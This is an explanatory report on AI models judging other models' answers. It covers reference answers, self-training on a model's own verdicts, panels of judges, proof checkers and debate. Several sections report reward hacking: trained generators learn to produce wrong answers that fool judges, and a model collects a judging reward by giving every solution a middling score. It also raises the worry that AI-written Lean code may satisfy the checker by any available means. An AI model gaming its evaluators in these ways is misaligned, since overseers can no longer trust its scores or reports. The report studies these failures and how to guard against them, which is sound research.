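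GPT-4o wrote the references for the main experiment. The most successful prompt, RefEval, states that the reference is effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check the responses' facts against the reference, consider how the reference meets the instruction, and compare how closely each response matches that approach. The judge should also mark down material that goes beyond the reference. A second prompt, RefMatch, asks only which response is more like the reference. The researchers compared both prompts with a reference-free version of RefEval and older prompts from the LLMBar benchmark.

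| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | none | 72.3% |
| LLMBar | the judge | 73.3% |
| LLMBar | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefEval without a reference | none | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

With the same LLMBar prompt, the judges scored only 0.7 points higher with GPT-4o's references than with their own, which is within the margin of error. The gap in the table is larger (79.1% against 73.3%) because it compares GPT-4o's references under the RefEval prompt with the judges' own under the LLMBar prompt. Most of that improvement came from telling the judge how to use the reference. Shi and colleagues didn't report how the 11 judges would do with RefEval and their own references.

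Writing their own references clearly improved the judges' accuracy on only one of the five datasets, from 61.7% to 66.7%. That dataset pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't but has an attractive tone or format. On the other four, accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +1.5 points. Writing a reference in advance seems to help most when the worse response is superficially appealing.

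GPT-4o also judged responses using its own answers as references. Its accuracy was 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. Its own answer therefore helped slightly as an example of what the instruction required, but lowered accuracy when GPT-4o judged responses by how closely they resembled it.

Weaker references did little harm. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, average accuracy on four datasets was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. In the finance experiment, however, a wrong reference was much worse than none. A mediocre response to an open instruction can still show the judge what the instruction asked for, while a wrong number gives it little useful information.

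It is less clear how much human references would add. An expert improved 23 of GPT-4o's references for the dataset of attractive but wrong responses, and GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the researchers had chosen 23 cases that GPT-4o had misjudged, so the edits could hardly lower its score. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.9% for the unedited references on the same dataset, higher than with the improved ones.

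The references also helped in training. Shi and colleagues had two small models compare their own responses and then learn from those comparisons. Models that judged with references from DeepSeek-V3 scored 2 to 6 points higher on two chatbot benchmarks after training than models that judged without references. Both gained clearly in coding and mathematics, but one gained much less on creative tasks.

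Kumar and colleagues found that a reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the original article, but their judges had a different task. They had to list the errors in a summary, and a judge can easily mistake a detail missing from the reference for an error. The judges in Shi and colleagues' experiment only had to choose between two responses. On summaries, their accuracy rose from 71.0% without a reference to 74.5% with RefEval.

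### Can a user tell whether self-reference will help?

A judge's own reference answer is most likely to help when a question has one right answer, the judge usually finds it, and the wrong candidates are persuasive. It is likely to do harm when the judge's answer is wrong, or when the judge treats every difference from its own answer as a mistake. In the finance experiment, GPT-4o gained 0.08 on pairs it could answer and lost 0.14 on pairs it couldn't, so its own references help overall only if it can answer more than 0.14 / (0.08 + 0.14), or 64%, of the questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the threshold is 36%.

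A user with no answer key can't tell which side of that line a judge is on. When the judge's answer differs from the candidate, either could be wrong, and the share of candidates accepted doesn't show whether the judge or the generator is more accurate. Suppose again that a judge accepts only candidates matching its own answer, and that two wrong answers match 20% of the time. The judge accepts 54.8% of candidates if it is right 90% of the time and the generator 60%, and also if those accuracies are swapped. But 93% of its verdicts are right in the first case and only 63% in the second.

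Consistent verdicts don't prove that a judge is accurate either. When Han and colleagues repeated part of the test without the key, Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, although it was rejecting nearly a third of the correct candidates. A judge can also get the overall accuracy nearly right while misjudging many individual candidates. With the literature passages but no key, Opus 5.5 put the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, because it rejected a third of the correct candidates and accepted a similar number of wrong ones.

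The user therefore needs some outside information, though perhaps not much. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample of questions with references before relying on it without them. To test self-reference, a user could run the judge on that sample with and without its own answers and see which verdicts are better. A small sample can be enough to rule out a bad judge, but not to settle a close case. If a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could easily be from 61% to 79%, a range that includes GPT-4o's threshold of 64%.

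Control answers can show whether a judge uses its reference sensibly. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, had judges grade three controls for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that doesn't score the reference solution well above the other two is unreliable. But this test can't reveal a wrong reference, because a judge would give that full marks too.

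Checking the references is more informative, and it takes less work than checking every candidate. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, an expert would have had to check 200 references instead of 1,200 candidates, then correct or replace the references that failed, about 60 of them for GPT-4o. When nobody can check the references, as with the unanswered questions in *UQ*, the only guide is results from easier questions, which probably overstate how good the judge's own answers are.

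## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgments?

A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer uses its verdicts as training data, because the generator learns to repeat the wrong answers that the judge approved.

The basic loop has four steps:

1. A model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model, prompted as a judge, scores them.
3. The developer pairs answers that scored well with answers that scored badly, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. A common method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO).
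4. The trained model writes the answers for the next round, and often judges them too.

Training a model on its own judgments requires no answer key, so in principle it could improve both the model's answers and its judgments for as long as there are questions to ask.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of judging, selected because they agreed with human rankings. In each of two rounds, the model then wrote four answers to each new instruction and scored them out of 5, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

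GPT-4 preferred each round's model to the previous one, by 55.5% to 11.7% after the first round and 47.7% to 12.5% after the second, with the rest ties. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%. But the 1,630 judging examples, which came from people, improved its judging more than self-training did. Agreement was 65.1% without them, so they added 13.6 points, while the two rounds of self-training added 3.

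The model showed little sign of getting more answers right. Its accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their loop could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better.

### Approval without accuracy

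In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers and train on its verdicts. Zhou compared a judge's approval with an answer key that played no part in the training. Zhou kept the model's answering accuracy low by asking for a short structured answer and switching off its reasoning.

On the 1,319 test problems, training raised the judge's approval from 71.6% to 93.8%. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

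The excess of approval over accuracy breaks down in the same way as the overacceptance on MMLU-Pro:

approval − accuracy = wrong answers accepted − correct answers rejected

where each term is a share of all answers. With *p* for the generator's accuracy, the right-hand side is (1 − *p*) × FPR − *p* × (1 − TPR).

Before training, about 209 of every 1,000 answers were correct. The judge accepted 515 of the 791 wrong answers and rejected 8 of the correct ones, so it accepted 507 more answers than were correct. After training, only 202 of every 1,000 answers were correct, but the judge accepted 938, so it must have accepted at least 736 of the 798 wrong ones.

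A judge can't accept more wrong answers than the generator produces, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the generator's error rate, 1 − *p*. The limit in the next table uses the generator's accuracy before training.

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
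| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

The limit follows almost entirely from arithmetic, since no judge can approve more than 100% of answers, although Chenyu Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experimental finding is that the gap came close to the limit when the generator was often wrong. A poor judge can also have a small gap. With reasoning switched on, the gap was under 9 points, but the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

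Approval could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the wrong answers became more convincing. To separate these explanations, Chenyu Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to the same judge. The later answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

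In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key, the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, which confirms that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points in that run. A generator that can't reason at length has few ways to become more accurate, so the experiment shows what happens when producing convincing errors is much easier than producing right answers. Even then, when Chenyu Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma 3 12B, approval rose sharply in only three of five runs and stayed roughly level or fell slightly in the other two.

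*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K math problems, using separate judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge, and found that using its raw scores as the reward made training settle too early on whatever the judge preferred. It therefore uses the scores only to adjust another reward, which is based on how well the model's answers agree with one another.

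Reward hacking may be less severe when the judge reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking with judges that don't reason. When generators were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, also rose. But the stronger judge is itself a language model, so either the answers improved or the generators found ways to get higher scores from both judges without improving them.

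### Do other judges catch the errors?

Chenyu Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

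Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the generator had learned only from its own verdicts. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes this as a blind spot the judges share. Their errors did overlap, but three independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers. Most of the panel's failure therefore comes from its members' leniency, and the overlap adds about 8 percentage points.

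Training directly on the panel's verdicts increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of them to accepting 85%.

Choosing among answers can have a similar effect without any training. Chenyu Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and submit the one it rated highest. With a single program per problem, the model's approval exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. Choosing from 16 widened the gap to 59 points but raised the success rate only from 27% to 29%. A judge with more programs to choose from is more likely to find a wrong one that it rates highly.

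### Making the judge answer first

Making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate in both cases, and the prompt that produced the 71.9% rate also told it to solve the problem itself and to reject the candidate if unsure. The sample contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single answer. But on the full test, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate also accepted about 1% of wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of correct ones.

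In this strict form of self-reference, the judge accepts only answers that match its own, so it accepts a wrong answer only if it gave the same wrong answer. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the questions the generator got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it answered as a judge, which puts the limit at about 7%.

The limit also provides a test of whether a judge works independently. A judge that solves 93% of problems but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be comparing candidates with an answer it reached on its own, so the candidate must be influencing its reasoning.

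Chenyu Zhou then took the training reward from the stricter judge. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed about the same.

Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge write more. In the runs with Gemma, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first was a Qwen model with reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same limit.

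### What if the judge is no better than the generator?

The 7% limit depends on an unusual setup. The same model generated and judged the answers, but as generator it had to answer without reasoning and was right 20% of the time, while as judge it could solve 93% of the problems. In ordinary self-training, the model has the same ability in both roles, and the same questions are hard in both.

The next table applies the matching rule to three invented cases. In the first, the judge is right 93% of the time, whether the generator is right or wrong. In the second and third, the judge and the generator are each right 40% of the time. Their errors are unrelated in the second case, but in the third the judge solves 85% of the questions the generator gets right and only 10% of the ones it gets wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 20% of the time in the first two cases and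 60% in the third.

| | Much stronger judge | Equal ability, unrelated errors | Equal ability, similar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge's own accuracy | 93% | 40% | 40% |
| Highest possible false positive rate | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Actual false positive rate | 1.4% | 12% | 54% |
| Approval | 19.7% | 23.2% | 66.4% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 6% | 31% | 49% |

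When the judge and the answering model have equal ability and make similar errors, the limit allows the judge to accept nine out of ten wrong answers. It actually accepts just over half of them, and nearly half of the answers it approves are wrong. The last column is probably the most realistic of the three, since the same model produces and judges the answers.

Training could widen the gap between how often the judge approves a model's answers and how often they are correct, because it rewards agreement with the judge even when the judge is wrong. A generator that learned to reproduce all of the judge's answers would have 100% approval and the judge's accuracy. Approval would exceed accuracy by 7 percentage points if the judge is right 93% of the time, and by 60 points if it is right 40% of the time.

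In the programming test, the effect again depended on the model's ability. When Qwen3-8B chose from 16 programs, approval exceeded true success by 38 points, and making the model commit to its own solution first reduced that excess to 23. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the excess from 59 to 64 points. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B, so greater ability stopped helping before the excess disappeared.

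### When self-training does raise accuracy

Self-training can work when the generator has room to improve and the judge's verdicts contain some information. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-training with training on an answer key. In the puzzles it used, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what each person says. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight.

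Each model wrote eight answers per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. If enough of the verdicts agreed, usually 60%, the answer counted as right or wrong, and otherwise the researchers dropped it. In a second method, the model criticized and revised its answers, then trained on pairs in which it had rejected one version and accepted the next. The table gives test accuracy, using the best agreement threshold for the Gemma models:

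| Model | Before training | Trained on own verdicts | Trained on own revisions | Trained on answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Training on its own verdicts gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 62% of the benefit of training with an answer key. With revisions, the largest model got 87%. The two models that started below 20% accuracy got less than a fifth. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. No model started between 17% and 31%, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range, and it will differ for other tasks.

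The researchers also tested two of the judges on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, while the smallest judge accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Qi and colleagues emphasize that the smallest judge rejected too many right answers, which left few good examples to train on. A more basic problem is that it accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were little better than chance.

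Judging improved along with generation. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 31 right answers and only 9 wrong ones. The test answers came from the training puzzles, so some of this improvement may not carry over to new puzzles, but it is evidence that judging can keep pace with generation during self-training.

The gains shrank quickly, however. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the same model's accuracy to 44.1%, whereas one such round followed by one with the answer key raised it to 53.2%. Its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8% over the three rounds. Training mostly made it more consistent on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. The benefit was even smaller on ordinary mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and didn't rise on GSM8K.

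Chenyu Zhou's generator may have failed to improve largely because it had little room for improvement. An answer key raised its accuracy by 3 points, compared with 15.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on the puzzles. Qi and colleagues also discarded answers on which the judge's verdicts were divided, which removed some of the judge's mistakes from the training data.

### A theory of why the gains level off

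Song and colleagues had found that the benefit of filtering fell almost to zero within a few rounds. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this leveling off with equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They measure generation ability by the average uncertainty of a single answer, *u*, and judging ability by the average uncertainty of the answer the model selects from several, *v*. Uncertainty is low when the model gives its answer a high probability. The gap is *G* = *u* − *v*.

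The theory assumes that both quantities fall faster when the gap is larger, and that *u* falls faster than *v*. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards a final value:

*G*(*t*) = *G*_final + (*G*_start − *G*_final) × e^(−*rt*)

where *t* is training time and *r* sets the speed. If *v* falls at a fraction *s* of the speed of *u*, the total improvement in generation is

*u*_start − *u*_final = (*G*_start − *G*_final) / (1 − *s*)

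If judging doesn't improve at all, *s* is 0 and the generator improves only by catching up with its own selections. If judging improves half as fast as generation, the generator gains twice as much, because the selections keep getting better as it catches up. The leveling off follows from the theory's assumption that judging improves more slowly than generation, which the theory doesn't explain.

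The equations also imply that a model that starts as the worse generator can finish as the better one. Suppose that two models both start with *v* = 8, that *s* is one half and that the gap eventually closes. The model that starts with *u* = 10 ends at 6, while the one that starts with *u* = 12 ends at 4. Sun and colleagues take the benefit of a larger starting gap as support for the theory, but a benefit large enough to reverse the models' order is hard to believe.

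Exponential curves closely fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty over ten rounds. Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%, although it never saw the answers. The fit is only modest support, since many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. The selected answers are also more certain almost by definition, because the method discards low-scoring answers and then picks the most certain of the rest. A gap measured this way therefore doesn't show that the model can recognize correct answers.

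Rewarding a model for certainty helps only if its more likely answers are also more often right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes the simplest version of this training, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives its answer. Such training reinforces answers that the model already gives a high probability, including wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues also added some answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. This raised accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but barely changed or slightly lowered it on GSM8K, where self-training had already brought both models close to 90%. Adding the outside answers early, late or gradually gave results within about two points of one another, as the theory predicts.

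### Training both roles together

A developer with an answer key for the training questions can use it to train the judge as well as the generator. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *V1* with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. In each training step, the model wrote solutions, a computer ran them against tests, and the model then compared pairs of the solutions and scored each one. The model earned one reward for solutions that passed the tests and another for scores that matched the test results.

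At first, the model earned the judging reward without becoming a better judge, by giving every solution a middling score that was never very wrong. The researchers stopped this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator could also drift towards writing empty or obviously broken programs, because these made judging easy. They prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

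With both fixes, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than one trained only to generate, depending on the benchmark. It was also better at choosing among 16 of its own solutions. It chose less well when it had practiced judging solutions it wrote before training began instead of fresh ones, presumably because its mistakes had since changed.

Chen and colleagues, whose small Qwen models learned to solve mathematics problems about as well by training only as judges, also tried combining the two roles. They compared doing both in every training step with alternating between periods of solving and periods of judging. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

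| Parameters | Trained only to solve | Both in every step | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Alternating was best at every size, but it beat training to solve by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that solving dominates when a model practices both at once. Other 2026 methods differ mainly in the order of training. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trains a model to judge first and then to solve, and *ReSI-Math* (2026) rewards both judging and solving using correctness labels that the model doesn't see.

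These methods can keep judging from falling behind generation during training, but they need outside labels. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a method that needs less supervision. It trains a judge on examples of good answers alongside the generator, without a program to check correctness. On one programming task, a generator trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook both comparison models trained with such a program, but only after 4,000 steps. Larger judges and longer training both improved results.

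*EvoLM* (2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) train a model to write both answers and the criteria for grading them, while a separate, fixed judge applies the criteria. As the answers improve, the criteria have to become more specific to distinguish good answers from bad. Training changes the criteria the judge uses, but not its ability to tell whether an answer meets them.

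Training without labels may also leave some judging ability unused. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic model criticizes or supports another model's answers in front of a judge. The critic's reward stopped rising early in training. The researchers then trained the critic on true labels, with the answering model held fixed, and it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

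## What can make a judge better than its own answers?

When a judge and a generator share a mistake, more judging of the same kind won't reveal it. The judge needs information that its own answer lacks. An expert's reference answer is the most direct source, but experts are slow and expensive. A judge from a different model family can help, though models from different families still share many errors. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper or more independent sources.

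### Combining many weak judges

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, although some judges are much better than others. The 33 judges that Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer. Their system, Weaver, gives the better judges more weight and needs very few labels to identify them.

Good weights would be easy to learn with plenty of labels. Weights learned from the full answer key beat equal weights by up to 11.2 points. But when Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned the weights from labels for only 1% of the answers, accuracy dropped by an average of 20.1%.

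Weaver instead relies mainly on how often the judges agree. It converts each judge's scores into accept-or-reject verdicts and drops the least reliable judges. If two judges' errors are unrelated, they will accept the same answers more often than chance only because both respond to whether an answer is correct. A little algebra turns Weaver's equations into

share both accept − *a*₁ × *a*₂ = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

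where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of answers that the two judges accept, *p* is the share that are correct, and *J* is a judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Calculating the left-hand side takes no labels.

Suppose that half of the answers are correct. Judges A and B accept the same answers 12 points more often than chance, A and C 4 points more often, and B and C 3 points more often. Dividing by *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25, gives the product of each pair's *J* values: 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The only positive values that fit are a *J* of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, so we can work out how good each judge is from how often they agree.

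Weaver still needs labels from 1% of the questions, or about 5 to 10, to estimate *p*. It then fits all the judges at once and combines their verdicts. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the judge's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. If A accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 9. If C accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the multiplier is only 1.5, so it would take six judges like C to outweigh one like A.

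In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, averaged over the four sets.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Ten top-ranked scoring models, equal weights | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

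Having a model check its own answers did no better than taking the first one. Weaver's judges were all open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so its advantage didn't come from access to a much stronger judge. But many were reward models, which developers train on human preferences or other labels to score answers. Some of Weaver's information therefore comes from people, even though it needs few new labels.

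The method works poorly when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose an exact copy of C replaces B in the example. The two copies always agree, so the equations give them a *J* of 1, as if they were perfect, and give A a *J* of only 0.16. With 33 different judges, the distortion should be smaller but in the same direction. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra judge helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared errors on hard questions. A panel of judges can also fail together when a generator trains on the panel's verdicts.

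Weaver can only choose from the answers it receives, and it did poorly on a set of olympiad problems where few of the 100 answers were correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they grouped the questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which a user without labels wouldn't know.

### Training a judge on known answers

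Training can teach a judge to recognize errors it would otherwise miss. Developers start with questions whose answers they know, so they can tell which verdicts are right. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate written evaluations that reach the right verdict. Direct preference optimization also uses evaluations that reach the wrong verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its own evaluation reaches the right verdict. Researchers often call a judge that writes out its reasoning a generative verifier.

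Such training can work well, as it did for the small Qwen models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. But generators keep changing, and a trained judge may not keep up with them.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hard mathematics problems. Four weaker generators solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. For each group of generators, the researchers trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the right answer from a pair. They trained each model in three ways, with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization or both, making nine judges per group.

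All nine judges trained on the weaker generators' answers were less accurate on the stronger generators' answers than on the weaker generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Some of this drop may occur because stronger generators make errors that are harder for any judge to catch. Comparing judges on the same test avoids that problem. On the stronger generators' answers, judges trained on such answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on the weaker generators' answers.

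In the reverse comparison, eight of the nine judges trained on strong generators' answers did worse on weak generators' answers, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, even though weaker generators' errors are usually easier to detect. The judges therefore seem to have partly learned to recognize the habits of particular generators. Developers can correct for this by training an existing judge further on newer answers. For the three judges trained by preference optimization, this closed most of the gap with judges trained from scratch on those answers.

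The judges had more trouble with new questions than with new generators. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that had not appeared in their training. The answers to both sets of questions were new, so the judges may have memorized the solutions to the training questions and compared the candidates with them. If so, some of the apparent improvement in judging was an improvement in answering those questions.

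The judges lost accuracy on unfamiliar questions from the same collection, so a developer can't assume that training on mathematics will carry over to tasks without known answers, such as judging a research proposal. Even where answers are known, someone has to keep collecting new ones as generators improve.

### Running the code

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. When the candidate answer is a program, the obvious check is to run it. The judge can then base its verdict on what the program does rather than on a prediction of what it will do.

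But running a program doesn't show what it should do. In Gozel's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave full marks to a program that merged ranges it should have kept apart, even though the model had correctly described how the program merged them. Seeing the output would probably not have changed the verdict. A test helps only if someone has written down the correct output, and a judge that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into them.

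Tests also cover only some of the possible inputs. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, 100 random tests have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000. Well-chosen tests can do much better than random ones, but choosing them requires some idea of where the program might fail.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can confirm that a result holds in every case. In Lean, the most widely discussed example, an author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions and basic assumptions called axioms.

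AI systems now use Lean for major results. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both combine the same products of entries, but the determinant subtracts some of them and the permanent adds them all. A computer can calculate the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with the grid's size. The proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent.

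Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to Anthropic's proof, the number of operations for an *n* × *n* grid must grow at least as fast as exp[*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)], where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof gives the same expression with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both expressions grow faster than any fixed power of *n* but more slowly than an exponential function. The two proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard of checking than a journal would normally require.

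Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Lean can check the logic without anyone reading all of that, but someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on to make sure they mean what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP.

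Suppose the formal definition of a circuit allowed addition but left out multiplication by mistake. A circuit that can only add can't compute the permanent of any grid with more than one row, so the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof, but the result would have no bearing on Valiant's conjecture.

Lean catches statements that claim too much. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, subtracting is the same as adding, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A statement that the permanent is hard to calculate in every number system would therefore be false, and a sound checker would reject any proof of it. But a checker will accept a valid proof of a true statement even if the statement is narrower than the author intended, or about something else.

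In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny uses seven tiny Lean files to demonstrate the problem. All seven compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another classifies 1 as prime. Listing the axioms each file uses exposes two of the tricks, and rechecking the finished proof exposes a third. The other three rely on misleading definitions or types and pass every automated check, including one by a separate kernel. A reader has to examine the statement and the definitions to notice them.

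These precautions matter more when an AI system writes the formal version as well as the proof, since it may have learned to satisfy the checker by any available means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that came without any. The post treats Lean code as valuable evidence but recommends several tests before trusting code written by AI, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof.

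A language model can help check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. This is still reference-free judging, but the text to judge is much shorter than the proof. Understanding the proof is a separate task. When OpenAI released its results, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that some had Lean certificates, although almost no human yet understood any of the proofs.

### Debate

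In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. The judge may be able to settle the specific point in dispute even if it couldn't have answered the whole question.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, and with letting the judge answer alone. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

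Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. The debaters quoted passages from it, and a tool confirmed the quotations were genuine. Even then, debate was no better than giving the judge the article.

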